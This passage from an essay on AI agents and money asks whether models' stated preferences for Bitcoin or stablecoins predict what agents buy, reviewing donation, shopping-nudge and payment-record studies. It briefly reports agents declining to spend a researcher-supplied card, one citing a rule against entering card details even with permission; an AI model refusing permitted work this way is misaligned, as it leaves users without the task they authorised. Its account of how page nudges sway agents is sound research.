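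Most of the refusals were about security, so they reveal little about which money a model prefers. In its visible reasoning, MiniMax called the offer a scam involving a stolen card. Codex advised the researchers to freeze the card. Claude's browser extension said it had a rule against entering card details even with permission. Claude Code had also found the draft paper in its working folder and guessed it was part of an experiment.

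The donations are hard to interpret too. Cesarano and colleagues ran each set-up once, so nobody knows whether the same agent would give to the same charity again. They report one autonomous purchase in one part of the paper and two in another. The agent that donated to the Electronic Frontier Foundation filled in the form but asked for confirmation before submitting it. Codex chose Wikimedia but asked the researchers to make the payment.

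Memory seems to have influenced one choice. The ChatGPT account with memory belonged to a security researcher, and the agent chose a digital rights organisation, explaining that it suited his field. Without memory, it chose a medical charity. One run of each is too few to measure the effect, but the explanation shows that the agent used information about the user in its reasoning. An agent that remembers whether its owner likes Bitcoin might likewise choose money to suit the owner.

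Cesarano and colleagues contrast the refusals with an Anthropic project in which a version of Claude ran a shop for weeks, buying stock and setting prices. They conclude that whether an agent can act economically depends on how an organisation deploys it as well as on the model. This seems right, and it also applies to the choice of currency. The researchers had supplied a payment card, so even the agents willing to spend could not choose between currencies.

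### What changes an agent's choice in a shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used no real money but gave the researchers much more control. Their software, ABxLab, alters a web page before an agent sees it. In a simulated online shop, agents opened two product pages, compared the products and put one in the cart. The experiment covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials.

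The researchers varied which product the agent saw first, matched ratings or prices in some trials, and added nudges, which are cues that may influence a choice without removing any option. These were short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also each made 50 choices between the same products, without matched ratings or prices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that an agent or person chose a product in the unmatched trials.

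| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

Most agents relied heavily on ratings. When ratings were equal, they relied on price, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product. When both ratings and prices were equal, nudges had more influence, adding 62 percentage points for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.

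Cherep and colleagues say that agents were more susceptible than people on every measure, but in their unmatched trials, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. Nudges had much larger effects on models in the matched trials, which had no human comparison. Averaged over all four features, though, every model was more sensitive than people.

Instructions about the user also had a strong effect in the six models tested. When told that the user had a tight budget, agents focused on price, often at the expense of quality. They followed expert endorsements nearly every time if told that the user valued expert recommendations, but endorsements had almost no effect if the user was said to distrust them.

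These results make it doubtful that a model's answer about five-year savings would predict what it does at a checkout. A "recommended" label beside one payment method, a small difference in fees or a sentence about the owner's wishes might easily outweigh the model's general preference. But this is an inference from shopping, and models may treat currencies differently from consumer products. Researchers could use the same software to test this directly by offering a card, a stablecoin and Bitcoin on one payment page and varying their fees, labels and order. They could then compare each model's choices with its answers in the March scenarios.

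### Why payment records are weak evidence

Records of payments by deployed agents involve real money and real sellers, but they don't settle whether a model's answers predict what it would buy. The operator, the person or company running the agent, usually chooses the wallet and the payment system, and has to consider taxes, accounting, fraud and what sellers accept. An agent whose wallet holds only USDC will pay in USDC even if its model would choose Bitcoin every time.

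Writing the preference for instrument *a* as P(*a* | *F*, *S*), with frame *F* and options *S*, makes the problem clear. Across all agents in a given frame, the share of payments made in *a* is

P(*a*) = Σ_S P(*S*) · P(*a* | *F*, *S*),

where P(*S*) is the share of payments for which the operator has provided the set of options *S*. If *S* contains only one instrument, the model's preference drops out.

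Suppose 90% of agent payments come from wallets that hold only stablecoins, and the other 10% come from wallets that also hold Bitcoin. If models chose Bitcoin for 36% of the payments from the second group, matching its share of the payment replies in March, Bitcoin would account for 3.6% of all payments. Even if they always chose Bitcoin from those wallets, its share would be 10%. Payment records dominated by stablecoins would therefore be compatible with almost any preference, as would records dominated by Bitcoin from a company that provides only Bitcoin wallets.

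Records would be more useful if they came from agents that had at least two funded payment methods the seller accepted and no instruction about which to use. The records would also need to include fees and the default option. Even then, the operators who offer such a choice may be unusually interested in crypto and may have written prompts that reflect that interest.

### From scenario answers to demand for a currency

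The Bitcoin Policy Institute's forecast depends on agents acting on their answers and on owners and sellers letting them. To create demand for a currency, agents must also hold it, not just use it to pass payments along.

Using a currency for payments can create little demand for holding it. The average balance an agent needs is its daily spending multiplied by the number of days it holds the money before spending it. An agent that spends $1,000 a day and buys stablecoins one minute before each payment holds an average of about 70 cents in them. If it keeps a week's spending in reserve, it holds $7,000. BlackRock reads the March results as showing that agents transact in stablecoins and save in Bitcoin. If so, demand for Bitcoin would depend mainly on how much agents save. The study did not measure how much they save, because its scenarios told the models how much they had.

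There are still reasons to take the answers seriously. Many operators will not specify every financial detail, so a model's leaning can settle what they leave open. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that such leanings matter most when the evidence is balanced. A few developers supply the models behind many agents, so a small leaning shared by those models could affect a lot of money. People already use these systems for financial decisions, and Wu cites research finding that share trading falls when ChatGPT is unavailable. Bitcoin led for savings and stablecoins for payments in both runs of the institute's study, which gives some reason to expect the same pattern from agents in a similar role.

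The case against using models' answers to predict what they will recommend or buy is currently stronger than the case for it. In the experiments on advice and shopping, information about the client or user changed models' choices substantially, but the March scenarios gave the agent no human owner. Most agents that were offered real money would not spend it. Studies of other traits found only a weak link between what models say about themselves and how they behave. Many preference experiments also ask for an immediate answer, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes as a fast, associative judgement rather than deliberate reasoning. An agent managing savings would probably reason for longer and look up current prices.

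The scenario answers are still useful for deciding what to test. A company that plans to let an agent choose its own reserves has good reason to check whether its model favours Bitcoin, and to state a policy if it does. Forecasting total demand also requires knowing how many operators will allow that choice and how much money their agents will keep, and neither can be learned by asking the models.

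Model updates, such as the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 that cut Bitcoin's share, make long-term forecasts even harder. An agent that bought Bitcoin as a five-year reserve would probably run on several models in that time, and any of them might sell.
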